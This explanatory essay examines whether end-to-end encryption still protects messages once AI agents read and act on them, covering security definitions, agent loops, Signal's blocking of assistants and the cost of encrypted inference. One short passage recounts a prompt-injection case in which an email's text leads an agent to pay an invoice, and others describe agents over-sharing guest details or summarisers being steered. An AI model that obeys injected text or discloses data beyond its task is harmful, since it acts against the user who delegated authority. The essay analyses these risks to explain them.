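# Do Encryption's Privacy Guarantees Extend to AI Agents That Act on User Data?

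## What does encryption promise, and what does an AI agent do with the data?

Encryption turns readable data into a form that nobody can read without a secret key. Messaging services, banks and cloud providers use it to keep data from eavesdroppers and thieves and, in some designs, from the provider's own staff. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop to carry out a task for a user, such as finding a free evening in the calendar, booking a restaurant and telling the guests. To do this, the agent needs the user's data in readable form and permission to act in the user's accounts. Cryptographers developed their basic definitions for a simpler situation, in which one person sends a message to another and an outsider tries to read it on the way.

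### Keys and the three states of data

Plaintext is data in its readable form, such as a text message, a photograph or a spreadsheet. An encryption algorithm takes the plaintext and a key, which is a string of random bits, and outputs a ciphertext. A decryption algorithm reverses the process for anyone who has the right key. The algorithms are usually public. Since Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle in 1883, cryptographers have aimed for systems that stay secure when the attacker knows everything about them except the key. In symmetric encryption, both parties share one key. In public-key encryption, the recipient publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a secret key for decrypting.

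Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use in a computer's memory while a program works on it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual practice in the cloud, which is to encrypt data in the first two states and decrypt it for processing. Hardware enclaves are meant to protect data in use by keeping a program's memory encrypted while it runs. An ordinary program can do little with ciphertext except store it or pass it on. A search or a summary therefore normally requires some machine to have the plaintext in memory, and the user's privacy depends largely on who controls that machine.

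Messaging is the clearest example of what encryption promises. A text message goes from the sender's phone to the messaging company's servers, and from there to the recipient. If the company encrypts each leg separately, its servers hold the message in plaintext. With end-to-end encryption (E2EE), which iMessage, WhatsApp and Signal use by default, only the participants' devices hold the keys, so the company relays ciphertext that it cannot read. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025) explain in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* that this protects the message text from hackers who break into the servers, governments that ask the company for it, and curious employees.

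### Confidentiality as a claim about an adversary

Confidentiality means that the wrong people learn nothing about the content. A precise definition has to say who those people are. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, traces the modern practice of defining security precisely to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave the first rigorous definition of message privacy. According to Rogaway, any such definition must specify what the adversary may do during the attack and what counts as success.

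The standard definition takes the form of a guessing game. Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, a university course note, sets it out as follows. A "challenger", who stands in for the honest user, picks a random key and keeps it secret. The adversary writes two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁, and hands both over. The challenger encrypts m₀ if a hidden bit b is 0 and m₁ if it is 1, and returns the ciphertext. The adversary may repeat this with as many pairs as it has time for, b staying the same throughout, and then outputs a guess b′. Its advantage is

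Adv = | Pr[b′ = 1 | b = 0] − Pr[b′ = 1 | b = 1] |

that is, the difference between how often it answers 1 when the truth is 0 and how often it answers 1 when the truth is 1. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every fixed c as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the key) grows.

An adversary who tosses a coin has an advantage of 0. If a bad scheme left the first letter of every message readable, the adversary could submit "Monday" and "Friday", look at the first letter and have an advantage of 1, the maximum. A secure scheme must therefore do much more than prevent the recovery of a whole message. Under E2EE, as Knodel and colleagues put it, an outsider must be unable to learn even what letter a message begins with or whether it contains a given word. Encryption need not hide the length of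 a message, which is why the two candidates must be equally long, and it does not by itself hide the fact that two people are in touch.

The game also places no condition on what a legitimate key holder does after decrypting. In a stronger version, the adversary may also have the challenger decrypt any ciphertexts except those the challenger produced for it in the game. No scheme could pass without that exception. But a recipient who reads a message aloud, or whose software forwards it, gives an outsider the very decryption that the exception rules out. The security proof remains correct but does not cover this case. *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, a chapter of the textbook Joy of Cryptography, gives the general rule that a security proof is a guarantee within one attack scenario, and that users who step outside that scenario do so at their own risk.

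Integrity and authenticity are easy to confuse with confidentiality. Integrity means that nobody can alter a message without the recipient noticing, and authenticity means that the message comes from its apparent sender. An expired 2023 draft at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, lists both separately from confidentiality in its definition of E2EE. A scheme can provide confidentiality without either. The one-time pad, the oldest scheme with a proof of secrecy, combines each bit of the message with one bit of a random key that the parties never reuse. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the content from the ciphertext, but anyone who flips a bit of the ciphertext in transit flips the same bit of the plaintext, and the recipient cannot detect the change.

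Wu therefore defines separate games for these properties. In the integrity game, the adversary collects ciphertexts and wins if it can produce a new one that decrypts without an error. Only the holder of a secret key can make a digital signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. In the signature game, the adversary may request signatures on messages of its choice, and it wins by producing a valid signature on a message for which it never requested one. If a stranger talks an agent that holds the key into signing a payment order, the signature is valid but is not a forgery, because the stranger requested it. Similarly, a message can be authentic even if its sender is hostile.

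### The agent loop

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Developers also call this software the harness. The model is often on a remote server, while the harness runs on the user's machine with access to local files (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, 2026).

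*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work together, a pattern common to agents in general. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model server. The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, such as a web search or a command to run. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Everything the model works from, including the results of earlier calls, has to fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle at one time.

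Codex, as Bolin describes it, does not rely on the server to keep the conversation, so each request includes the history. If the harness reads a private letter, it sends the letter to the server with every later request until the history grows too long and a condensed version replaces it. For customers who have opted out of data retention, the server returns the model's reasoning as ciphertext, the harness sends it back with the next request, and OpenAI stores the decryption key but not the data. This limits how much data accumulates on OpenAI's disks, but the server must still read the reasoning during the task for the scheme to work.

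Many agents also keep information from one task to the next. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) includes in an agent's memory its context window, the searchable document stores from which it retrieves passages, and the records of its past interactions. A fact from a message can therefore remain in memory after the task ends, and even after the user deletes the message.

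### Acting with the user's authority

Users give agents access to their accounts because an agent that can only read and answer questions is of limited use. User authority is the set of accounts, credentials and permissions that let an agent act as its user. When the agent sends an email from the user's account, the mail service receives a valid credential and treats the request as the user's own.

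*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) defends this arrangement by comparing agents to human representatives. It argues that the user keeps the same entitlement and only exercises it differently, provided that the agent keeps to what the user authorised. Agency law, the rules about people who act for others, sets the limit, so an agent that used its access to collect training data for its maker would be overstepping its authority. Applying the analogy in software takes two mechanisms, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes. Identity binding establishes whom an agent acts for, and delegation limits the authority it receives.

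A system can correctly identify who is making a request and still lose track of the limits on what they may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment (an instance of prompt injection, in which a model treats outside text as an instruction). The agent hands the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and pays. It can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the request. Computer scientists have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a program to use its authority on their behalf.

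### The path of one message

Green (2026), in *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents*, imagines a user planning a business dinner for six, including Mike, who is allergic to Sichuan peppercorn. Suppose Mike mentions the allergy in an end-to-end encrypted message and adds that he is free on Thursday. The user then asks an agent to arrange the dinner. Suppose also that the harness runs on the user's phone and the model runs on an ordinary cloud server without an enclave. The table traces the message and what the agent derives from it.

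| Step | Who holds plaintext | What encryption still does |
|---|---|---|
| Mike's phone encrypts and sends the message | Mike's phone | E2EE shuts out the messaging company and eavesdroppers |
| The messaging company relays it | Still only Mike's phone | The same |
| The user's phone decrypts it | Both phones | E2EE has delivered what it promised |
| The harness copies it into a prompt | Both phones, now with a second copy on the user's | Nothing while the data is in use |
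| The harness sends the prompt to the model | The phones and the model server's operator | Encryption of the connection shuts out eavesdroppers, but not the operator |
| The model outputs a search request and the harness runs it | The search company also holds the query | The same, with the search company at the far end |
| The harness returns the results to the model and may save a note | The model server's operator again, and whoever runs the memory store | Depends on who holds the store's key |
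| The agent sends invitations | The email or calendar provider and the guests also hold the invitation's text | Usually protects the connections only |

Up to the third row, the message has had the protection Mike expected. He could never have stopped the user from showing it to someone else, and E2EE is not designed to prevent that. But now software routinely copies the message, and Mike may not know the agent exists.

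The search request can draw on Mike's message without repeating any of his words, as in "Table for six on Thursday, no Sichuan peppercorn." E2EE confidentiality, in the strict sense that Knodel and colleagues use, covers anything an outsider could derive from the message's content, so it covers this request too. How much the search company learns depends on how the model words the query. Green considers an agent that sends a more powerful outside model thirty detailed facts about the guests and asks it to find a restaurant. That would be efficient, but it would disclose far more than the booking requires.

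The choice of tool also affects who sees the data. Saving a file to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, while emailing it, as Stanley and colleagues point out, reveals it to both the email provider and the recipient. These disclosures can happen even when every connection is encrypted and no cipher is broken, so one has to ask at each step which of encryption's promises still hold and against whom.

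## Is a chat still end-to-end encrypted if an AI assistant can read it?

E2EE protects Mike's message until it reaches the user's phone, where an agent can read it and pass it to a model. Whether the chat is still "end-to-end encrypted" depends on where that model runs, and on whether E2EE promises to protect messages only until delivery. In a paper posted in December 2024 and revised in March 2025, Knodel and colleagues argue that some AI features are compatible with E2EE and others cannot be. The group, made up of cryptographers, AI researchers and lawyers mostly at New York University, says a messaging company that feeds chats to an incompatible feature by default should no longer call them end-to-end encrypted without qualification.

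### Who counts as an end?

In their terms, an endpoint is a sender or recipient together with the devices that person has set up for messaging. Everyone else is a third party, including the company that runs the service and any firm it hires. If Alice writes to Bob through platform A, and A hands some of the processing to company B, then A and B are both third parties to that message. But if Alice asks A's assistant about the weather, A is the recipient of her question. The same assistant can therefore be a recipient of one message and a third party to another.

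The protected content is whatever the provider states or implies that E2EE covers, along with anything derived from it. This includes an AI summary of a chat, and even a yes-or-no answer about whether Bob sounded angry.

Hardly any popular app fully meets this standard. When someone sends a web link in Signal, for instance, the app can show a preview of the page, which requires an outside party to process the link. The paper accepts small exceptions like this if users can turn them off. It ranks apps on a five-step scale, and no major app reaches the top step, strict E2EE. In March 2025, it placed Signal and WhatsApp on the second step, Zoom on the third because users have to turn E2EE on, and Telegram on the fourth because it offers E2EE only chat by chat. Apps without E2EE are on the last step.

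The authors do not treat an AI assistant as a small exception, because it may process large parts of a conversation. An app that adds an assistant incompatible with E2EE falls to Zoom's level if users can switch the assistant off entirely, to Telegram's if they can switch it off only in particular chats, and to the bottom of their scale if they cannot switch it off. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system Meta has since built to summarise WhatsApp messages inside hardware enclaves on servers. The authors rate enclaves below E2EE, so their scale would now put WhatsApp no higher than Zoom.

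### Training on messages and running a model on them

A company can use messages to train a model, or it can run a finished model on them to produce a summary or a reply. Knodel and colleagues conclude that a chat is no longer end-to-end encrypted if its messages are used to train a model that other people can query. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text almost word for word, and attackers can write queries that extract them. Knodel and colleagues suggest thinking of a trained model as a bundle of its training data. Anyone who queries a model trained on private messages therefore receives the result of a computation on those messages, which the strict definition counts as disclosure even if the model never outputs a recognisable sentence from them.

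Training a model on users' messages falls short of E2EE even with privacy techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much the model can depend on any single entry in its training data. If two training sets differ in one entry, the probability of any given outcome can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. At ε = 0.1, that still allows a difference of about 10 per cent, whereas the standard security definition for encryption allows only a negligible one. Only ε = 0 would match E2EE, and that requires leaving the messages out of training.

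In March 2025 the major platforms kept E2EE messages out of training, but messages could still reach it indirectly. Users could let Siri pass requests to ChatGPT, and if they were logged in to an OpenAI account, OpenAI could train on those requests unless they had changed a setting.

Running a model on messages is different because it doesn't have to retain any of their content. The paper advises companies to run the model on the user's own device where possible. If the processing has to happen elsewhere, third parties must be unable to see or use the content without breaking encryption, and the content must be used only to fulfill that user's requests. The verdicts on the main arrangements follow.

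| Arrangement | Who can read the message, besides the people in the chat | Verdict of Knodel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs on the user's phone | Nobody | Compatible with E2EE |
| The model runs on an ordinary server | The server's operator | Incompatible |
| The model runs in a server enclave | Nobody, if the hardware and its software hold | Better than an ordinary server, but not E2EE |
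| The server computes on ciphertext | Nobody, if the mathematics holds | Compatible, but impractical for large models in 2025 |
| The user pastes the message into a chatbot | The chatbot's operator | No breach of E2EE, since the user disclosed the message |

An ordinary server can keep a lot of user data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, examined what happened when people used Google's Gemini assistant to write WhatsApp messages. By default, Google stored the messages indefinitely, allowed staff to review them and used them for training. If users turned off the activity history, Google still kept their interactions for 72 hours. Its documentation said these interactions would not be reviewed or used for training, but EFF found no technical barrier to either.

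Local processing avoids all of this, so Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) find it less concerning in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. But phones cannot run the largest models. Apple's system, as Knodel and colleagues described it in early 2025, handled simple requests on the phone with a model of about three billion parameters, sent harder ones to enclaves in Apple's data centres and, with the user's permission, passed some to ChatGPT. Software on the phone chose among the three using criteria Apple had not published. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a question-and-answer page for developers, an Apple product manager confirmed that Apple offers organisations no way to allow only the on-device features, although administrators can turn individual features off.

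"On the device" also describes only where the model runs, and an agent can still send data elsewhere. The web search for a restaurant without Sichuan peppercorn discloses part of Mike's message even if the model that wrote the query runs on the phone. The paper's approval of local models was mainly meant for summaries and drafting, and it applies to agents only as long as nothing derived from the chat leaves the phone.

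Even a summary that never leaves the phone can misrepresent the conversation. Suppose Alice has been away from a group chat, and Eve words her messages so that the summariser misreports what Bob wrote. Alice then reads something Bob never sent, much as if Eve had altered his message in transit. Knodel and colleagues leave open whether to call this a failure of integrity, since Alice can still scroll back and read the originals. An agent may act on the summary before she has checked them.

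### Why an enclave falls short

A model in a server enclave still processes messages as plaintext on a third party's machine, where only the hardware prevents the operator from reading them. Knodel and colleagues accept that this is a substantial improvement on an ordinary server, but they object to treating it as the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption.

Their reason is that the two guarantees depend on different assumptions. E2EE depends on correct software, uncompromised phones, and encryption based on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. An enclave depends on the design of a chip and on everyone who manufactures, assembles and installs it. They call the two guarantees incomparable because neither set of assumptions contains the other. They add that widely used ciphers have withstood decades of scrutiny, while researchers continue to find flaws in enclaves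 already in use.

E2EE already depends on hardware, since a compromised phone exposes every chat on it. Sending a message on to an enclave adds another dependence, because the message still has to pass through both phones. The user then needs both the phones and the enclave to be secure.

### What a company may claim, and what it must ask

Most people never examine any of this, so much depends on what companies tell them. Knodel and colleagues argue that a messaging company should not make an unqualified claim of E2EE if the content of any conversation goes to a third party by default, and that an asterisk leading to a footnote is not enough of a qualification. They criticise the notice that WhatsApp showed in November 2024 to people opening a chat with Meta AI for the first time. The notice said that their "personal messages" remained end-to-end encrypted. Many readers would have taken this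 to include what they were about to type, but messages to Meta AI went to Meta, which could use them to improve its AI.

Calling an app end-to-end encrypted can have legal consequences in the United States. In their conference slides, Knodel and colleagues infer from the Federal Trade Commission's 2020 case against Zoom that an app marketed this way must use end-to-end encryption throughout the processing of the relevant data, have it on by default and meet industry norms.

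The paper recommends that AI features in encrypted apps stay off until the user turns them on, and that apps ask separately for consent to use the assistant and to train on the data. It acknowledges that consent offers limited protection because hardly anyone reads privacy policies. It defends the opt-in rule mainly because people who do nothing keep the protection they had. Apple followed this rule when it released Apple Intelligence with iOS 18.1, but by iOS 18.3 the features were on by default.

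### Does the promise end at delivery?

The cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed the paper in January 2025 but did not accept all of its conclusions. He did not list his objections, but his account of E2EE differs from the paper's on an important point. He describes the technical guarantee as keeping plaintext from everyone except the participants' devices and anyone the participants or their devices choose to share it with, and he treats what happens after delivery as a separate matter. On this reading, a phone that uploads decrypted messages to an AI company does not break E2EE.

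Green does not think this settles what users are owed. He separates the guarantee from the promises companies make about it. Apple tells customers that it cannot decrypt their iMessages. If an iPhone sent the decrypted text to other Apple servers that could read it, the encryption would still be working as designed, but Green asks whether Apple's assurance would still be accurate. He largely agrees with the paper about enclaves, which he considers far weaker than encryption but much better than servers that a company's employees can log in to.

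Knodel and colleagues concede that nothing in end-to-end encryption stops a phone from sending out plaintext. They compare this to a friend showing your letter to other people, except that the friend has to decide to show it, whereas a company can set up phones to send copies automatically. For the same reason, they distinguish a built-in assistant from a user who pastes a message into ChatGPT. That user discloses one message and doesn't break any promise the messaging company made. A built-in assistant routinely discloses messages across a whole population of users, and the company encourages its use despite having promised not to look at those messages.

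The argument intensified in 2026, when Apple and Google released assistants that can read whatever is on a phone's screen, Siri AI and new versions of Gemini. Signal had not integrated either of them. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, Signal's president, Whittaker (2026), argues that these assistants capture the content of Signal chats and make it available to whatever local database or remote server they are using, after which Signal has no control over it. An app can only run in the conditions that the operating system sets, so Whittaker concludes that Signal can no longer guarantee privacy independently, however good its encryption. She calls this an "existential threat" to Signal. EFF similarly holds that an operating system's AI should never access encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in.

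Neither side believes that an agent breaks the cipher. Those who think the guarantee ends at delivery can fairly reply that Signal always depended on the operating system, which has to handle the plaintext to display it. Copies of messages could end up outside the app even before agents existed. Techlore's *How the FBI Read Signal Messages Without Breaking Signal* (2026) recounts how investigators recovered deleted Signal messages from an iPhone's notification database.

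The new assistants change how often an operating system reads a chat, and why. Operating systems could already read chats, and sometimes did so to show an alert, but Apple and Google now advertise this as a feature. Green's boundary is the workable one for a security proof, because no proof can cover everything a recipient's device might do. Knodel and colleagues have the better case on product labels, since customers take "end-to-end encrypted" as a statement about who can see their messages.

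The five-step scale does not quite address Whittaker's complaint. It grades an app by how the app itself works, but Apple can add an assistant that reads the screen without changing Signal's code. It is hard to see why Signal should get a lower grade for that, or how it could ask users for consent on Apple's behalf.

### Keeping an agent off the screen

Signal has instead tried to keep the assistants out. It first did so on Windows, where Microsoft's Recall feature takes screenshots of the user's apps every few seconds to build a searchable history. In May 2025, Signal's Joshua Lund announced a "Screen security" setting that is on by default in Windows 11 (jlund, 2025, *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*). The setting flags the chat window so that Windows doesn't capture it, and screenshots show a blank frame instead (SecurityWeek, *Signal Adds Screenshot-Blocker to Thwart 'Windows Recall'*).

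The flag applies to every program that takes screenshots. According to heise online's *Messenger Signal criticizes Microsoft's recall*, it therefore blocks visual and reading aids for people with disabilities, unless they turn the protection off. Lund complained that Microsoft gave developers no proper way to exclude an app from Recall, so Signal had to use a tool intended for something else.

In November 2026 Signal extended the method to phones. On iOS 27 it blocks all screenshots of the app, including the thumbnail shown when the user switches between apps. The setting, "Block Siri AI", is on by default (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*). Users can turn it off to take their own screenshots, but doing so also restores the assistant's access.

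Signal needed a different approach on Android because many manufacturers' versions do not let it reliably tell when a user has tried to take a screenshot, so a permanent block would make screenshots fail without explanation. According to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), Signal waits until it detects an AI assistant asking to read the screen, then turns on Screen security and shows a prompt with the option to turn it off again. Users who turn it off there will not see the prompt again for 90 days. This automatic protection fails on phones where Signal cannot detect the assistant, but users can turn on Screen security themselves.

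Whittaker admits other gaps. Signal's Mac app doesn't block screenshots because Signal found no reliable way to do so. This matters particularly in the European Union, where Apple (2026) announced that Siri AI would be available on Macs but not on iPhones when iOS 27 launched. Blocking screenshots also doesn't stop an agent from finding messages in the device's files. Finally, agents from other companies, such as Meta's Muse, ask users for extensive permissions during setup. Whittaker objects that many of these agents rely on accessibility settings, which exist to help people use their apps.

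Apple introduced its remedy in October 2026, a month before Signal's, when iOS 27.2 added an "Exclude Apps" setting. *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI* (Klosowski, 2026) explains that EFF had asked for the setting earlier that year because many AI features need cloud processing, so the content of a secure messaging app may leave the device without the user's knowledge. The setting lets users stop Siri, Search and suggestions from reading the apps they choose. Once users have excluded Signal, they also cannot call up Siri to ask about a Signal chat on the screen.

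macOS 27 has the same setting, and Signal advises its Mac users to turn to it, having nothing better to offer them. It leaves ordinary screenshots alone, which makes it a more precise tool than Signal's block. But users have to find it and add each app themselves, and it covers only Apple's own features. It also works only as well as Apple enforces it, so it does not give Signal back the independence that Whittaker wants.

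Google offers less. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* reports that Gemini users can turn off automatic screen reading only for all apps at once, and that they can still ask Gemini about the screen manually.

All of these blocks work from outside the assistants, and Signal does not fully know how the assistants work. Whittaker writes that its developers spent months on forensic investigation to find out how they access app data. She asks Apple, Google and Microsoft for proper documentation and a simple way to opt an app out of AI access through the screen, files, notifications and other system interfaces. She thinks enclaves would not meet this demand because the same companies would still decide how much privacy anyone gets. She reports that some of the companies, including Apple and Google, are now discussing the matter with Signal.

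### The person who never chose the assistant

Mike can turn on all of these settings and an agent can still read his messages, because the settings only affect his own phone and the agent is on his friend's. Signal's help page, *Screen Security*, warns that the setting does not stop anyone from taking a screenshot on another device. Signal's block protects Mike because it is on by default, so his friend does not need to know about it as long as they leave it on.

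OpenAI announced a ChatGPT plug-in for Apple's Messages app on 20 August 2026. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages*, ChatGPT can read and summarise a user's messages, draft replies and send them, either automatically or after the user approves each one. iMessages between Apple users are end-to-end encrypted, as are a growing number of messages between Apple and Android phones. But the person at the other end has no reliable way of knowing whether ChatGPT is reading the messages or wrote the reply.

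OpenAI says it keeps message content on the user's computer and does not save it to its servers unless the user chooses to store conversations in the cloud. But even when OpenAI doesn't store the conversation, it still processes it when someone uses the plug-in, so a third party in Knodel and colleagues' sense handles text that Mike wrote for one friend.

The plug-in falls between the two cases they contrast. As with pasting, a user chose to bring in ChatGPT, and OpenAI never promised Mike anything about iMessage. But the user may have made that choice once, months ago, and the software can go on reading every new message. Freedom of the Press Foundation regards this as "a human trust problem" more than a technical one, since a contact could always have taken screenshots and uploaded them anywhere, but it grants that AI amplifies the risk. A friend usually takes a screenshot after noticing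 something in particular, whereas an agent asked to catch up on the week's messages will read all of them.

In groups, the risk grows with every member. If one person in ten lets an outside agent read their messages, and people decide independently, a chat with ten other people has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one such agent. Green raised a version of this problem in January 2025, when he imagined one member of a WhatsApp group turning on a service that uploads everyone's decrypted messages to WhatsApp. The other members would still see the end-to-end encryption notice at the top of the chat, and he asked how its wording should change.

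Consent as companies now collect it does not cover this case. EFF's opt-in rule requires consent only from the device's owner, but the device also holds other people's words. Knodel and colleagues acknowledge that individual consent does not cover group settings and list group consent among the things a company must consider, but they do not work out a procedure for it. Requiring every member's consent before an assistant may read a chat would respect Mike's wishes, but it would also let one person in a large group refuse for everyone else.

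A messaging app could at least show when a participant has connected an agent, or let a sender mark a conversation as off-limits to assistants. Either measure would depend on the recipient's software to report the agent or enforce the restriction.

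## Can an agent work on data that stays encrypted?

Most of the disclosures described so far happen because a server needs the plaintext to run a model on it. Two cryptographic techniques avoid this. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on ciphertext and return an encrypted result. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) splits the data among several computers so that none of them can read it alone. In 2025 Knodel and colleagues considered computation on ciphertext impractical for large models. It is still slow, and even a fast version would protect the data only until the model produced its output, which for an agent is often a message to somebody else.

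### Calculating with ciphertext

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a system called Themis to run Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on encrypted data. The user's device converts the prompt into lists of numbers, encrypts them and sends them to the server, along with "evaluation keys" that allow calculation but not decryption. The server runs all 32 layers of the model on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result, which the device decrypts with a secret key that never leaves it.

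This works because the encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The server can add or multiply encryptions of 6 and 4 to get an encryption of 10 or 24, without being able to read any of these numbers. In CKKS, the scheme that Fan and colleagues use, one ciphertext can hold tens of thousands of numbers, and the server adds or multiplies them all at once. The results are slightly inexact, which a language model can tolerate.

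But a ciphertext starts with a fixed number of levels and loses one with each multiplication (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *MOAI*, 2026). Decryption fails once the levels run out, so the server has to refresh the ciphertext before then. This procedure, called bootstrapping, restores the levels without revealing the contents, but it is slow. In *Cachemir* (2026), another system for Llama 3 8B, bootstrapping took about 75 per cent of the running time on an ordinary processor.

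### Splitting a number between two servers

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines multi-party computation (MPC) as a way for several parties to compute a function together so that none learns more about the others' inputs than the output reveals. A phone user can take part by splitting their data between two servers that run the computation.

Suppose the private number is 6, the size of the dinner party, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. (Real systems use a large power of two.) The phone picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 58, and sends it to server A. The phone sends 48 to server B, because 58 + 48 = 106, which is 6 modulo 100. Each server then applies a very small linear layer, 3x + 5, to its share. Only server A adds the 5, since otherwise it would count twice.

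| Step | Server A | Server B | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive a share | 58 | 48 | 6 |
| Multiply by 3 | 74 | 44 | 18 |
| Server A adds 5 | 79 | 44 | 23 |

The phone adds the two results and gets 23, which is 3 × 6 + 5. Server A was just as likely to receive 58 for any other number of guests, so it learns nothing from its share, and the same is true of server B. But the two servers can recover the 6 if they compare shares, so the user needs two operators who will not collude.

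A real layer has thousands of inputs, but each of its outputs is still a weighted sum plus a constant. If the servers know the weights, they can compute the whole layer without exchanging any data, a property that *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* (2026) calls linear homomorphism.

### Why the other steps cost so much more

Multiplying two private numbers is harder. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, does this in its attention step, which compares the words of the prompt with one another, so both factors come from the user's data. If the servers hold shares of 6 and 4, the product includes terms that multiply server A's share of one number by server B's share of the other, and neither server can calculate those terms alone.

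The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. Someone prepares it in advance and gives each server a share of all three. Let a = 31 and b = 72, so that c = 32 modulo 100. The servers work out and reveal 6 − a = 75 and 4 − b = 32, which say nothing about 6 and 4 because neither server knows a or b. They can then compute shares of

c + 75b + 32a + 75 × 32 = 8,824, which is 24 modulo 100,

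and 24 is 6 × 4. Every such multiplication requires the servers to exchange data and use up a fresh triple. Reusing random numbers to hide different values is unsafe. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, note that if two secrets have the same mask, subtracting the masked values reveals the difference between the secrets.

The non-linear parts of a transformer are harder still to compute on encrypted data. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, needs exponentials and a division, and normalisation needs a square root. CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server has to approximate these functions with polynomials or repeated calculations. Fan and colleagues show that the polynomial degree sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the range of inputs. Language models produce a few unusually large internal values, which widen that range for all the others. A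 higher degree requires more multiplications and therefore more bootstrapping.

Comparisons, such as checking whether a number is negative, are often the difficult part of MPC. Each server holds only a random-looking share of the number, which doesn't reveal the answer, so the servers need a longer exchange to find it without revealing the number.

Multiplying by large tables of weights takes most of the effort in an ordinary model, but the non-linear steps take most of it in a private one. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) describe this reversal in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ROSETTA*, found that the non-linear steps took more than 70 per cent of the time Cachemir needed to generate a token (a word or part of a word). They therefore moved some of these steps to a second encryption scheme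 that can look up values in a table, which cut one reciprocal calculation from about 45 seconds to 5.

### How slow is it now?

The table lists some of the best recent results. A "pass" is one run through the model, and an ordinary language model makes one pass for each new token.

| System | Model | Time | Data exchanged or prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, FHE | BERT-base, a small text-analysis model | 2.4 minutes per input, averaged over a batch | Encrypted input and result |
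| Fan and colleagues, FHE | Llama 3 8B | 6.1 minutes per pass over 128 tokens | Encrypted input and result |
| Yu and colleagues, FHE | Llama 3 8B | 5.2 minutes per token, not counting the time to read the prompt | Encrypted input and result |
| Ma and colleagues, two-server MPC | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 seconds per pass over 64 tokens | 160 GB of single-use key material, plus traffic during the pass |
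| SIGMA (2024), two-server MPC, as reported by Das and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 38 seconds per pass | 19 GB exchanged, plus 419 GB of key material |

MPC looks much faster here, but the times exclude preparing and delivering the key material, which the servers cannot reuse. The times also depend on a fast connection between the servers. Ma and colleagues estimate that a slower network would raise the time for BERT-base from 1.1 seconds to about 10.

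Even systems of the same kind are hard to compare. Cachemir's developers reported that it runs Llama 3 8B at 1.6 minutes per token on an Nvidia A100 chip. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt Cachemir in their own software, also on an A100, it took 8.2 minutes per token. Das and colleagues examined 62 private-inference systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs was directly comparable. That pair was comparable because one system's developers had deliberately reimplemented the other.

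Forough and colleagues put the overhead of FHE and MPC at 100 to 10,000 times. The results for 8-billion-parameter models roughly fit that range. Das and colleagues report that an unprotected 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token. If we allow a generous 50 milliseconds for an unprotected 8-billion-parameter model, the MPC system of Ma and colleagues is about 200 times slower and the FHE system of Yu and colleagues is about 6,000 times slower.

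The range looks optimistic for larger models. Das and colleagues project an overhead of three to five orders of magnitude at 70 billion parameters, or about two minutes to several hours per token. The largest model in their survey run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record that had stood since 2024, while public models had passed a trillion.

Agents make the delay worse because they generate a lot of text the user never sees. At 5.2 minutes per token, a tool call of 60 tokens would take more than five hours, and one request can lead to hundreds of calls. With the two-server system, 60 passes would take under 11 minutes but use nearly 10 terabytes of key material. Hardware enclaves add less than 7 per cent to the running time in benchmarks cited by *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026). This helps explain why companies have chosen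 them for large models.

Small, fixed calculations on encrypted data are already practical. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) reports that one such calculation, part of a safety check for agents, takes the server about 171 milliseconds, excluding network time, and needs no bootstrapping. An agent could therefore run its language model on the phone and use encrypted computation elsewhere for narrow jobs, such as searching a store of encrypted memories.

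### A server that does not follow the rules

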